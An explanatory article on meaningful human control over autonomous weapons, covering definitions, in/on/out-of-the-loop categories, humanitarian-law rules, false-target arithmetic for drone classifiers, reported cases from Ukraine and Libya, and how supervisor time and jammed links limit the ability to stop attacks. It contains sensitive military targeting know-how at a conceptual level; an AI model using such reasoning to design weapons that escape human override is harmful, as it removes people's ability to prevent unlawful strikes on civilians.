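# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, physical and cyber

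## What autonomous weapons and human control are

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without anyone intervening. Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to be their decision. Governments have debated both for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose protocols prohibit or restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. When its review conference closed in November 2026, the parties had still not decided whether new rules on autonomous weapons should be legally binding, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

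### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This wording comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and is the most commonly cited, according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). Other governments use similar definitions, though the US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have never agreed on one.

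A test of this kind covers some fairly simple machines. The Phalanx gun on warships can fire on incoming missiles by itself, based on settings such as the missiles' speed and altitude. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), a law-journal article by two professors at the US Naval War College, classes such guns separately as "automatic" defences because they are fixed in place and purely defensive. But that distinction rests on where and why a navy uses the gun, which still selects its own targets. The sensor pattern that triggers an attack, here a certain speed and altitude, is the weapon's target profile. None of this requires artificial intelligence, although AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain. Even without AI, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

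A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, gives the American Predator and Reaper as examples, since neither takes off, selects a target or launches a missile without direct human input. They can steer themselves for parts of a flight, and they circle or return to base if the radio link fails, but this autonomy is limited to navigation and the crew still chooses the target.

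Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition, since a person decides whether to act on the recommendation. The Pentagon puts its own AI tools in this category. An official told Bloomberg that they "do not autonomously select or strike targets", in a report NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. But if an officer approves every recommendation within seconds and has no other information, the software has in practice selected the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right, which would mean rewriting the definition. The test by function also covers cyber weapons (software that damages computers or what they run) when they pick their targets without their operator.

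### In, on and out of the loop

In a 2012 report calling for a ban, Human Rights Watch sorted weapons under three labels according to a person's role in controlling them. Schmitt and Thurnher match these labels to the American terms.

| Position of the person | What the person does | US term | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the loop | Must approve each attack | Semi-autonomous | A fire-and-forget missile that locks onto a target the pilot has identified |
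| On the loop | Watches and can stop an attack | Human-supervised autonomous | The Aegis, Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences |
| Out of the loop | Takes no part after activation | Fully autonomous | None in US service in 2013 |

A person can be in the loop without steering the weapon. A pilot who fires a fire-and-forget missile chooses the target, and the missile then guides itself to it. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a supervised system differs from a fully autonomous one only in having a person who monitors it and can override it. That person is "on" the loop. If the link to that person fails and the weapon keeps operating, the person is "out" of the loop, even though the weapon's hardware has not changed.

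The border between "in" and "out" is also unclear at one point. Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Three particular radars at a known airfield are clearly such a group. It is less clear whether any radar of a certain type that switches on somewhere in a valley qualifies, because the operator has only described the target and the weapon detects what fits the description.

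Militaries have reasons to give people less direct control over weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher note that remote operation ties up staff, that an enemy can easily jam a radio link, and that combat may move too fast for a human operator. The Pentagon revised American targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it, which is equivalent to "on the loop." It also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

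### Where a person can act

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and destroys itself in the strike. An army that wants to clear a valley of air-defence radars could use one that detects radar signals, compares them with a stored library, and dives on a match.

People shape that attack first through design and testing. Engineers choose which signals go into the library, how closely a detected signal has to match, and what the munition does if two radars transmit at once or none does. Tests should show how often the munition mistakes a weather radar or an airport radar for a military one. A mistake made at this stage will be in every munition the factory ships.

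Planners then draw the boundaries of the search area, set the hours of the attack and find out what else is in the valley. If there is an airport at the northern end, they can move the boundary south. At activation, a commander decides that the attack should go ahead, based on that morning's intelligence.

An operator with a radio link to the munition can follow it in flight and call it off, which puts the operator on the loop. If there is no link, nobody can change the plan after launch, even if a radar crew has since parked beside a clinic. A timer or a coded boundary can still stop the munition, but somebody has to set it before launch, and the radar crew's move to the clinic won't trigger it.

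Scherer distinguishes three kinds of human influence over a weapon. Direction means setting the terms of its operation, from its programming to the battlefield order; monitoring means observing what it does; and control means intervening in real time. Once the link is gone, the munition is under human direction only. "Out of the loop" therefore describes the flight, and people still act at every stage before it. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise write that a fully autonomous system is never entirely free of humans, because someone has to program its parameters and someone has to decide to use it in a particular place. There is disagreement over whether this involvement is enough.

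### Engagement, mission, campaign

Whether a weapon can operate without people is a separate question for an engagement, a mission and a campaign, but participants in the debate often treat the three as one. An engagement is one attack on one target. A mission is everything the weapon does between activation and its end. A campaign is a set of operations that resupply keeps going for weeks.

The radar-hunting munition can complete an engagement alone because it can find the signal and dive on it without human help. It can complete a mission alone if it can also reach the valley, search it, and end its flight harmlessly when no radar transmits. It cannot fight a campaign, because it destroys itself in its first successful strike. Before a second strike, people have to build another munition, truck it forward, prepare it and launch it.

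An answer to one of these questions is therefore a poor guide to the others. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an estimate that a single Predator takes at least 55 people to operate, and they expect the number to fall as autonomy rises. But that count includes technicians and intelligence analysts as well as pilots, and autonomy in the engagement replaces whoever picks the target and fires, not the technicians who repair the engine. Similarly, a weapon that depends on mechanics and truck drivers for its next mission may need nobody for its next attack. The people who supply it can refuse to let another mission begin, but that does not stop a munition already in flight.

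### The legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought, already applies to autonomous weapons. Most of the argument about these weapons concerns three of its rules. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it proves unlawful.

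For the radar hunter, distinction is the easiest of these, provided that military radars sound different from civilian ones. Proportionality is harder because a receiver tuned to radar signals cannot detect people standing near the antenna. The planners have to make the judgment in advance, for every spot in the valley where a radar might appear and for the whole time the munition is in the air. That judgment becomes less reliable as the area grows and the flight lengthens. The duty to call off an attack cannot be fulfilled if nobody can reach the weapon. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross sees autonomous weapons as a challenge to compliance with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit.

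Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that this confuses the weapon with its use. They argued that existing law would already forbid some conceivable designs, while others would be unlawful only when someone used them in the wrong way. They also thought a ban premature, since by their account no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage, and they warned that it might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians. The radar example gives their distinction some support, because the same munition could be defensible when used over an empty desert for twenty minutes but not over a city for six hours. Whether its use is defensible then depends heavily on the person who sets those limits.

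### Versions of meaningful human control

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapons. By 2014 it had become a central theme of discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons could both endorse it, partly because it had no agreed definition. International humanitarian law does not contain the term, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

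One version of human control concerns the operator. Following earlier work, Liu and Xu describe control as the ability to make informed choices, in adequate time, that influence what a system does. An operator may lack the information, the time or the power to do this. For example, the operator may see the radar on a screen but not the clinic behind it, see both with only two seconds left, or send an abort command that the munition can no longer carry out. A munition without a link to its operator fails this version if the choices must come during the flight, but may pass if choices before launch also count. Much of the diplomatic argument depends on which reading a government has in mind.

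The American standard is looser. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, place and time before launch, then have no further contact with the weapon. The word "appropriate" lets the level of judgment vary with the case. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, it added a flowchart for reviewing new weapons and a working group to oversee the process, but the trade publication Breaking Defense reported no major new limits. It is hard for outsiders to judge how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about them.

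In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, unless "in the loop" includes the person who launches it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A munition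 without a communications link would seem to fail this test in flight. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that shortens testing or curtails the judgment of commanders and operators. As he describes them, the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area and allow for termination.

The memorandum also bars companies from keeping the ability to disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI developer Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous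 weapons.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, proposed a theory of meaningful human control. They based it on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, "guidance control", which holds that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons for and against acting. From this they derived two conditions for human control of a machine. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it (tracing).

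Neither condition requires a communications link or a person pressing a button, so a munition that flies without an operator could in principle meet both. A system fails tracing if its operator approves every strike without understanding how the software chose the target, even though the operator is in the loop. The radar-hunting munition has difficulty with tracking because it cannot detect a clinic beside the antenna, which would be a strong reason to hold off. Planners can compensate by confining the search to places where such reasons are unlikely to arise. The theory is more useful for identifying who is responsible than for helping engineers decide what to build, and Liu and Xu concede that meaningful human control works more as a philosophy of control than as a specific, actionable theory.

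Some military researchers would drop the phrase "meaningful human control". Hepworth and colleagues argue that it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command", based on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and leaves the method to subordinates. But mission command depends on trust and on a shared understanding of what the commander wants, and a munition that matches signals against a library has no such understanding. When the researchers consider whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, their answer for several of them is "Yes and No". They also report that the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts has moved away from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

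## Weapons that select and strike targets without a person

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that pick their own targets, mostly against ships, missiles and radars. More recently, reports from Ukraine have described small drones that search for vehicles, fuel tanks or soldiers. Readers can't judge those reports without knowing which parts of an attack the drone carried out alone.

### The steps of an engagement

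An autonomous weapon searches its sensor measurements for an object, compares the object with its target profile, and attacks if the match is close enough. The sensor can measure heat, movement, shape or speed, according to the Red Cross description in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). In a simple mine, one trigger does all of this. A drone that hunts tanks with a camera performs these steps separately, and each can go wrong.

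Fog, darkness or the drone's own movement can spoil the image it starts from. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* gives the example of the Uran-9, an unmanned combat vehicle that Russia sent to Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors were useless while it was moving. The Uran-9 was remotely controlled, but an autonomous vehicle with the same sensors would have had the same trouble.

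Software then has to find the objects in the picture. From far away, a tank covers only a few pixels, and a tree or a wall may hide half of it. The software may miss the tank or mark a shed as a vehicle. Later steps cannot recover an object the software missed, because they work only on what it has found.

A modern drone typically recognises tanks with a classifier, which is software trained on many labelled pictures. The classifier scores each object by how closely it resembles a tank. Kallenborn warns that such software depends heavily on its training data, so it might recognise an unobstructed tank on a sunny day but fail in snow, or in a country with different plants and buildings. An enemy can also fool it. In civilian tests, a few stickers on a stop sign misled a self-driving car. Even a perfect classifier would establish only that something looks like a tank. The tank could be a wreck,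 its crew could be surrendering, or it could belong to the side that launched the drone.

Before launch, someone sets the score at which the drone will attack. Lowering this threshold makes the drone attack more tanks but also more tractors. Setting it therefore means deciding how many civilian vehicles an army will risk hitting for each tank, though the engineer who enters the number may not think of it that way.

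Finally the drone dives, and it may miss. The dive may take several seconds, and in that time the target can drive off or somebody can walk up to it. General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO supreme commander in Europe, told The Cipher Brief that machines can have far better sensors than people but are not good at noticing "the bus full of school children about to roll by the target".

### False targets

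Suppose a drone's classifier recognizes 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. These rates are hypothetical, but a manufacturer could advertise them as good. If the drone searches a district with 10 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it flags on average 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 tanks and 0.02 × 500 = 10 civilian vehicles, so about half of the vehicles it flags are civilian.

Even a 2% error rate on civilian vehicles produces this result because there are fifty times as many of them as tanks. If *T* is the number of tanks, *C* the number of civilian vehicles, *h* the share of tanks that the software catches and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it mistakes for tanks, then the civilian share of everything it flags is *fC* / (*fC* + *hT*).

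An operator reviewing these 20 images on a screen could reject the tractors. Without an operator, the drones attack every flagged vehicle for as long as any drones remain. A single drone that attacks the first match it finds has roughly an even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

A smaller search area can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where planners draw it:

| Search area | Tanks | Civilian vehicles | Tanks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of flags |
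| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole district | 10 | 500 | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| The wood where the tanks are parked, and the road beside it | 10 | 50 | 9.5 | 1 | 10% |
| An arbitrary tenth of the district | 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 1 | 51% |
| Whole district, after the tanks have left | 0 | 500 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Shrinking the area always reduces the number of civilian vehicles at risk. It makes any one attack more likely to hit a tank only if it excludes a larger share of the civilian vehicles than of the tanks. To ensure that, the planners have to know roughly where the tanks are, which means they have already done part of the target selection themselves. The last row is the most worrying for a weapon that nobody can recall, because intelligence that was right at launch can be wrong an hour later, and the drone will keep mistaking cars for tanks.

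A stricter threshold can have a similar effect. If it lowers the catch rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.2%, the drone flags 8 tanks and 1 civilian vehicle across the whole district. One or two more tanks escape as a result.

Real errors also tend to cluster instead of being spread evenly at an average of 2%. A classifier that is good at telling tanks from cars may be bad at telling tanks from excavators, which becomes a serious problem near a large building site. There is little public evidence on how current weapons perform. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, considers automatic target recognition in Russian drones prone to a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

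An autonomous weapon is much less likely to strike civilian objects by mistake where few of them resemble the target. Hardly any civilian object flies at a warship at the speed of a missile, and few civilian transmitters emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. Federico Borsari, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, expects autonomous targeting to stay confined to missions of this kind, such as attacks on air defences, where training data are plentiful and civilians are easy to distinguish. The older weapons fit his expectation well, but some of the drones in Ukraine do not.

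### Mines, ship guns and radar hunters

Kallenborn counts land and sea mines as extremely simple autonomous weapons. Once laid, a contact mine explodes when a ship's hull strikes it, whether the ship is a destroyer or a ferry. An encapsulated torpedo is more selective. The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War design, was a moored mine that released a homing torpedo when its sensors detected a submarine.

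Borsari would call mines "automatic" because they always respond to the same trigger in the same way. He reserves "autonomous" for weapons that adjust to their surroundings. The distinction is useful for predicting what a weapon will do, but no person chooses the victim of either kind.

The US Navy describes its Phalanx gun as "autonomously performing its own search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions", in a fact sheet quoted by Saxon (2016) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*. Phalanx can therefore complete an engagement unaided, including checking whether it has destroyed the target, though its crew can watch and stop it. Saxon cites a 2015 estimate that at least thirty countries have defensive systems supervised in this way. He also describes South Korean and Israeli border guns that can detect approaching people and respond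 with lethal force, but his sources are press reports from 2006 and 2011, which are weaker evidence than a navy's account of its own gun.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can circle for up to nine hours, according to Borsari, and attacks radars that transmit within an area and frequency range that an operator has selected in advance. On Saxon's reading, the last human decision is to launch it, since nobody judges the individual target.

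The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, has given two incompatible accounts. Its promotional material describes Harpy as operating autonomously, "detecting, engaging and destroying emitting enemy radar". In a June 2015 email to Saxon, the company insisted that a person takes part every time the weapon acquires a target, and that current versions have no loitering mode. A company has reason to exaggerate a weapon's autonomy in a brochure and to understate it to a legal scholar, so neither account is conclusive. Still, the brochure describes the product in detail, and in 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, also listed Harpy among the robotic weapons then in use. Harpy is probably the best-documented example of a weapon that searches for its targets over a wide area.

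### Homing on a target that a person chose

With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a pilot finds the target on a video screen and marks it, and software steers the drone for the last seconds of the attack. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Both armies now use it routinely, mainly because jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact (Hindustan Times, *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*).

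VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack, by a quadcopter called Bumblebee. Jamming had already brought down two ordinary drones sent to some warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. The Bumblebee's pilot pointed its camera at the eastern side of a warehouse while his navigator compared the picture with a digital map and confirmed the target. The pilot then flipped a switch, and the drone dived by itself. Near the ground it lost its connection to both men, but it kept the building in view and exploded against the outer wall. According to the manufacturer's documents, Bumblebee had made more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025. If its pilots always choose the target in this way, those flights do not make it an autonomous weapon.

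Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, according to Hindustan Times. In trials that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry added that a human decides when to use the technology. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* that some drones can fly a route alone by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps, but that everything on the battlefield still largely has a human in the loop.

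Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases is harder to classify. Ukraine smuggled drones close to the bases in trucks and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to Ukraine's account, as relayed by UNIAN, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People had chosen the bases and routes, but it is less clear whether a person or the software chose each aircraft.

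### Drones that search

The first widely discussed claim that a drone had attacked people on its own concerned the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces opposing the warlord Khalifa Haftar may have used it autonomously against his troops in 2020. According to Borsari, the panel could not substantiate that the drone was in autonomous mode. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the software identifies and tracks targets but needs an operator to engage them, and an engineer who had worked on the drone told Borsari the same in private. Both have an interest in denying the claim, so their statements do not disprove it. But the UN report does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone without an operator's decision, let alone killed anyone that way.

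In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, made a more direct claim. He told *New Scientist* that in 2024 Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut in a self-targeting "Terminator Mode". The drones sent back no video. Operators flew piloted drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten had destroyed a truck and killed "a couple of soldiers". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts the interview.

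Kokhanovskyy is describing his own industry's work and has a stake in how people see it. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Without video, the link between the drones and the deaths is an inference, and many other weapons were in use at that front. But he was admitting to something Ukraine's rules forbid, so pure boasting is a less likely explanation.

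If his account is right, the drones had almost no target profile, because they were set to destroy everything they encountered. The only protection for civilians or Ukrainian soldiers was the choice of where to send the drones. The test happened only once. One academic who spoke to *New Scientist* took this as a sign that keeping humans in the loop was militarily more effective, but the ban may explain it just as well.

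The best-documented case is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Andrew Kramer investigated it for *The New York Times*, and his report appeared elsewhere as *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Russian operators programmed a small fixed-wing drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, according to Ukrainian officers and drone experts, the drone selected its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men.

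The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six transmitted radio signals. That makes a remote pilot very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the software chose the target, because a drone without an antenna can also fly to coordinates that somebody entered beforehand. The stored images of terrain explain how the drone kept to its course, but this technique isn't new. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images with stored scenes in the 1980s.

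The onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin that costs a few hundred dollars, is also ambiguous evidence because it can run both software that homes in on a target a pilot has marked and software that searches for one. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the module was genuine, but this did not establish what program it was running. The code seems to be stronger evidence than the module itself, which Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module was unencrypted and that its code revealed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

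The evidence for autonomous targeting is good, since the physical findings fit the officials' account and a Molniya without an antenna has no other obvious use for a list of target types. But the decisive evidence is the code, and outsiders have to take the word of officials from one party to the war for what it contained. The officials showed reporters two drones that had come down largely intact, but as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out, the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the *Times* article.

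It is also unclear how much the software chose. Hindustan Times reports that the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. In Kramer's account, they decided to attack a particular petrol station, a civilian site, and the software chose only what to hit there. According to local air-defence officials, Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks in petrol stations, and at recruitment offices. If so, the software was designed to look for civilian objects and did not mistake one for a military object.

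Other reports, on thinner evidence, suggest that drones that search for targets are spreading. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of Molniyas of this type every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence also says the Russian V2U drone, which carries the same Nvidia chip, selects targets autonomously. AIN's study with the Molfar Intelligence Institute treats Russian weapons that keep homing after losing contact as an established fact, but attributes the claim that some search for and choose targets to Ukrainian intelligence. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine has run tests in Russian-annexed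 Crimea with systems that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

### Whether fully autonomous weapons exist

Some experts doubt that anyone has a fully autonomous weapon. Breedlove told The Cipher Brief that "there are no truly autonomous weapons". He argued that a human chooses the area, teaches the machine to recognise the target, sets its rules for what, when and where to attack, and launches it. But he also described weapons that go out and "kill targets that they autonomously recognize as the target", which is nearly the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. His standard seems to exclude any weapon that people configure and launch, so he could accept everything the brochure says about Harpy and still say it isn't truly autonomous.

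Hepworth and colleagues take a narrower position, that it would be difficult to point to a fully autonomous weapon that anyone has successfully deployed. They wrote before the *New Scientist* and *Times* reports appeared, and they were responding to fears of weapons that operate across a wide battlespace for extended periods with no supervisor to turn to. Nothing in the public record comes close to that. Their claim is also limited to successful deployments, and the Zaporizhzhia drone hit the wrong building. Borsari uses another standard. He defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that learns and changes its own rules, and when he wrote, around 2024, he saw no evidence of any on the battlefield. The Zaporizhzhia drone would probably not have changed his mind, since Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track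 specific objects".

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, which all campaign for a treaty, issued a joint statement quoting Amnesty's Carolyn Horn as saying there were growing reports that autonomous weapons "are already being tested, integrated, and deployed" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The statement gives no examples. Its definition resembles the Pentagon's and would include Phalanx and arguably the sea mine, both of which armed forces had used for decades before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons.

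Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) is more specific and gives Ukraine as an example of deployment, linking to a December 2025 *New York Times Magazine* article. An apparent copy of that article, posted online as *Ukranian Drones*, only partly supports this example. It describes weapons in which AI controls several steps in a row, but says that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a combat mission. Drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

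Much of this disagreement disappears once one asks separately about a single attack, a whole mission and a campaign:

| Weapon | One attack without a person | A whole mission without a person | A campaign without people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sea mine | Yes | Yes, while it lies armed | No, it explodes once |
| Phalanx | Yes | Possible, but a crew normally supervises | No, people reload and maintain it |
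| Harpy | Yes, according to the brochure | Yes, within a preset area | No, it destroys itself |
| Bumblebee | No, a pilot picks the target | No | No |
| Ukrainian quadcopters, 2024 | Yes, according to a drone maker | Yes, on the same account | No, people launched each drone |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia | Probably, at a site that people chose | Probably, from launch to impact | No, people launched each wave |

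Human Rights Watch is right about the first column, and the evidence is decades old. The sceptics are right about the last column, because no public report describes a weapon that can keep operations going for weeks without people. Hepworth and colleagues' position on the middle column is weaker if the Harpy brochure is accurate, although a weapon that searches a preset area for nine hours is still far more limited than the roaming machines critics first feared.

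Disagreement remains over the facts about a handful of drones, especially what software the Zaporizhzhia Molniya was running, and over how precisely a person must specify a target to have chosen it. An operator who marks one tank has chosen a target, while one who sends a drone to destroy whatever it meets near Bakhmut has not. An operator who sends a drone to a named petrol station, where software will pick out a propane tank, is somewhere in between. The CCW text excludes weapons that attack targets chosen by people, so a government could use this uncertainty to argue that the text does not cover its drone.

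It may also become harder to establish whether a weapon chose its own target. As Hindustan Times points out, a drone that homes in on a marked target and one that searches for its own can share the same airframe, camera and computer. They differ in their software and in whether a person made the final choice. Investigators learned about the Zaporizhzhia drone's software only because the module was unencrypted.

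## When a supervisor can still stop an attack

A person on the loop can stop an attack only if they notice that something is wrong and can get the order to the weapon in time. Noticing is hard when the machine is usually right.

### The time budget

A supervisor's time works like a budget. It starts as the time until impact, and everything the supervisor has to do uses some of it:

time left = *d* / *v* − (time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to send the order)

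Here *d* is the distance at which sensors first detect the approaching object, and *v* is its speed. If the result is negative, the order comes too late.

Suppose the sensors of a warship's automatic gun first detect a missile 15 km away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 50 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in about 17. In that time, the supervisor has to check whether the object is an enemy missile and stop the gun if it is a friendly aircraft. If the supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 7 to understand it, 5 to decide and 1 to press the button, the whole response takes 16 seconds. These response times are assumptions, though 7 seconds is the shorter of the two time limits that Horowitz and Kahn gave people to identify an aircraft in a picture in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

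| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From first detection to impact | 50 s | 16.7 s |
| Left after the supervisor's 16 seconds | 34 s | 0.7 s |
| Left if the gun opens fire when the missile is 2 km away | 27.3 s | −1.6 s |

The last row is the realistic one because the gun has to fire before the missile arrives, so an order to hold fire has to come even earlier. Against the faster missile, this supervisor cannot give that order in time.

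If the supervisor doesn't act in time, the default setting determines what happens. When the gun needs approval for each shot, it doesn't fire, and the missile hits the ship. If it's set to fire unless somebody stops it, it shoots at whatever it has detected, even if that is an airliner. A navy that moves from the first setting to the second protects its own sailors better but puts people in nearby aircraft at greater risk.

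A supervisor also has less time for each decision when several threats appear at once. Five missiles that appear together leave 10 seconds for each, even at the slower speed, and the supervisor in the example needs 16. Hepworth and colleagues expect armies to give each soldier more robots to control, which would divide a supervisor's attention in the same way.

Understanding is the hardest item to quantify. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Vignard points out that operators who get used to surprising behaviour from AI lose one sign that something has gone wrong. Two automated systems can also push each other into absurd results while each follows its own rules correctly. Vignard's example is a pair of online booksellers whose pricing software raised the price of a textbook that normally costs less than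 $40 to over $23 million before anyone noticed. Two armed systems reacting to each other this way could start a fight before their supervisors understood what was happening, and software that attacks other software can move even faster.

Automation can give a supervisor more time as well as take it away. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force reports a general's claim that AI cut the time to get threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Earlier detection also adds time. If a missile travels at 900 metres per second, detecting it 10 km farther away adds 11 seconds, but a low-flying missile can stay hidden behind the horizon until it is close.

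The argument from speed is much stronger for defence than for attack. A quadcopter that locks on to a truck from 500 metres and flies at 25 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds, so its supervisor has about as little time as the sailor facing the fast missile. But nothing is about to hit the drone's owner, so the designers could make the drone circle until somebody confirms the target, an option the warship's crew does not have. Circling would use some battery life, increase the risk that the enemy shoots the drone down, and give the truck a chance to drive away. An army may decide that these drawbacks are too great.

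### How the link fails

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel. If an operator's transmitter is 10 km from a drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km from it, the jamming reaches the drone 100 times as strongly as the commands. The ratio gets worse as the drone nears its target, because armies usually put jammers close to whatever they want to protect. The link is therefore weakest when the operator has the best view of the target and the most reason to change the decision.

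Hills and buildings also block signals, and a drone drops behind them as it dives. That may be why the Bumblebee quadcopter lost contact with its pilot near the ground. The command and video links can also fail separately. A jammer beside the target affects the drone's receiver, which picks up commands, more than the operator's, which picks up video. The operator may still see a family walk up to the truck but be unable to call off the attack.

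A working link can still be too slow for a supervisor to stop an attack. Hepworth and colleagues list limited bandwidth, delay and unstable signals among the difficulties of working with robots in war. If the picture is two seconds old and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the drone is 50 metres ahead of where the picture shows it.

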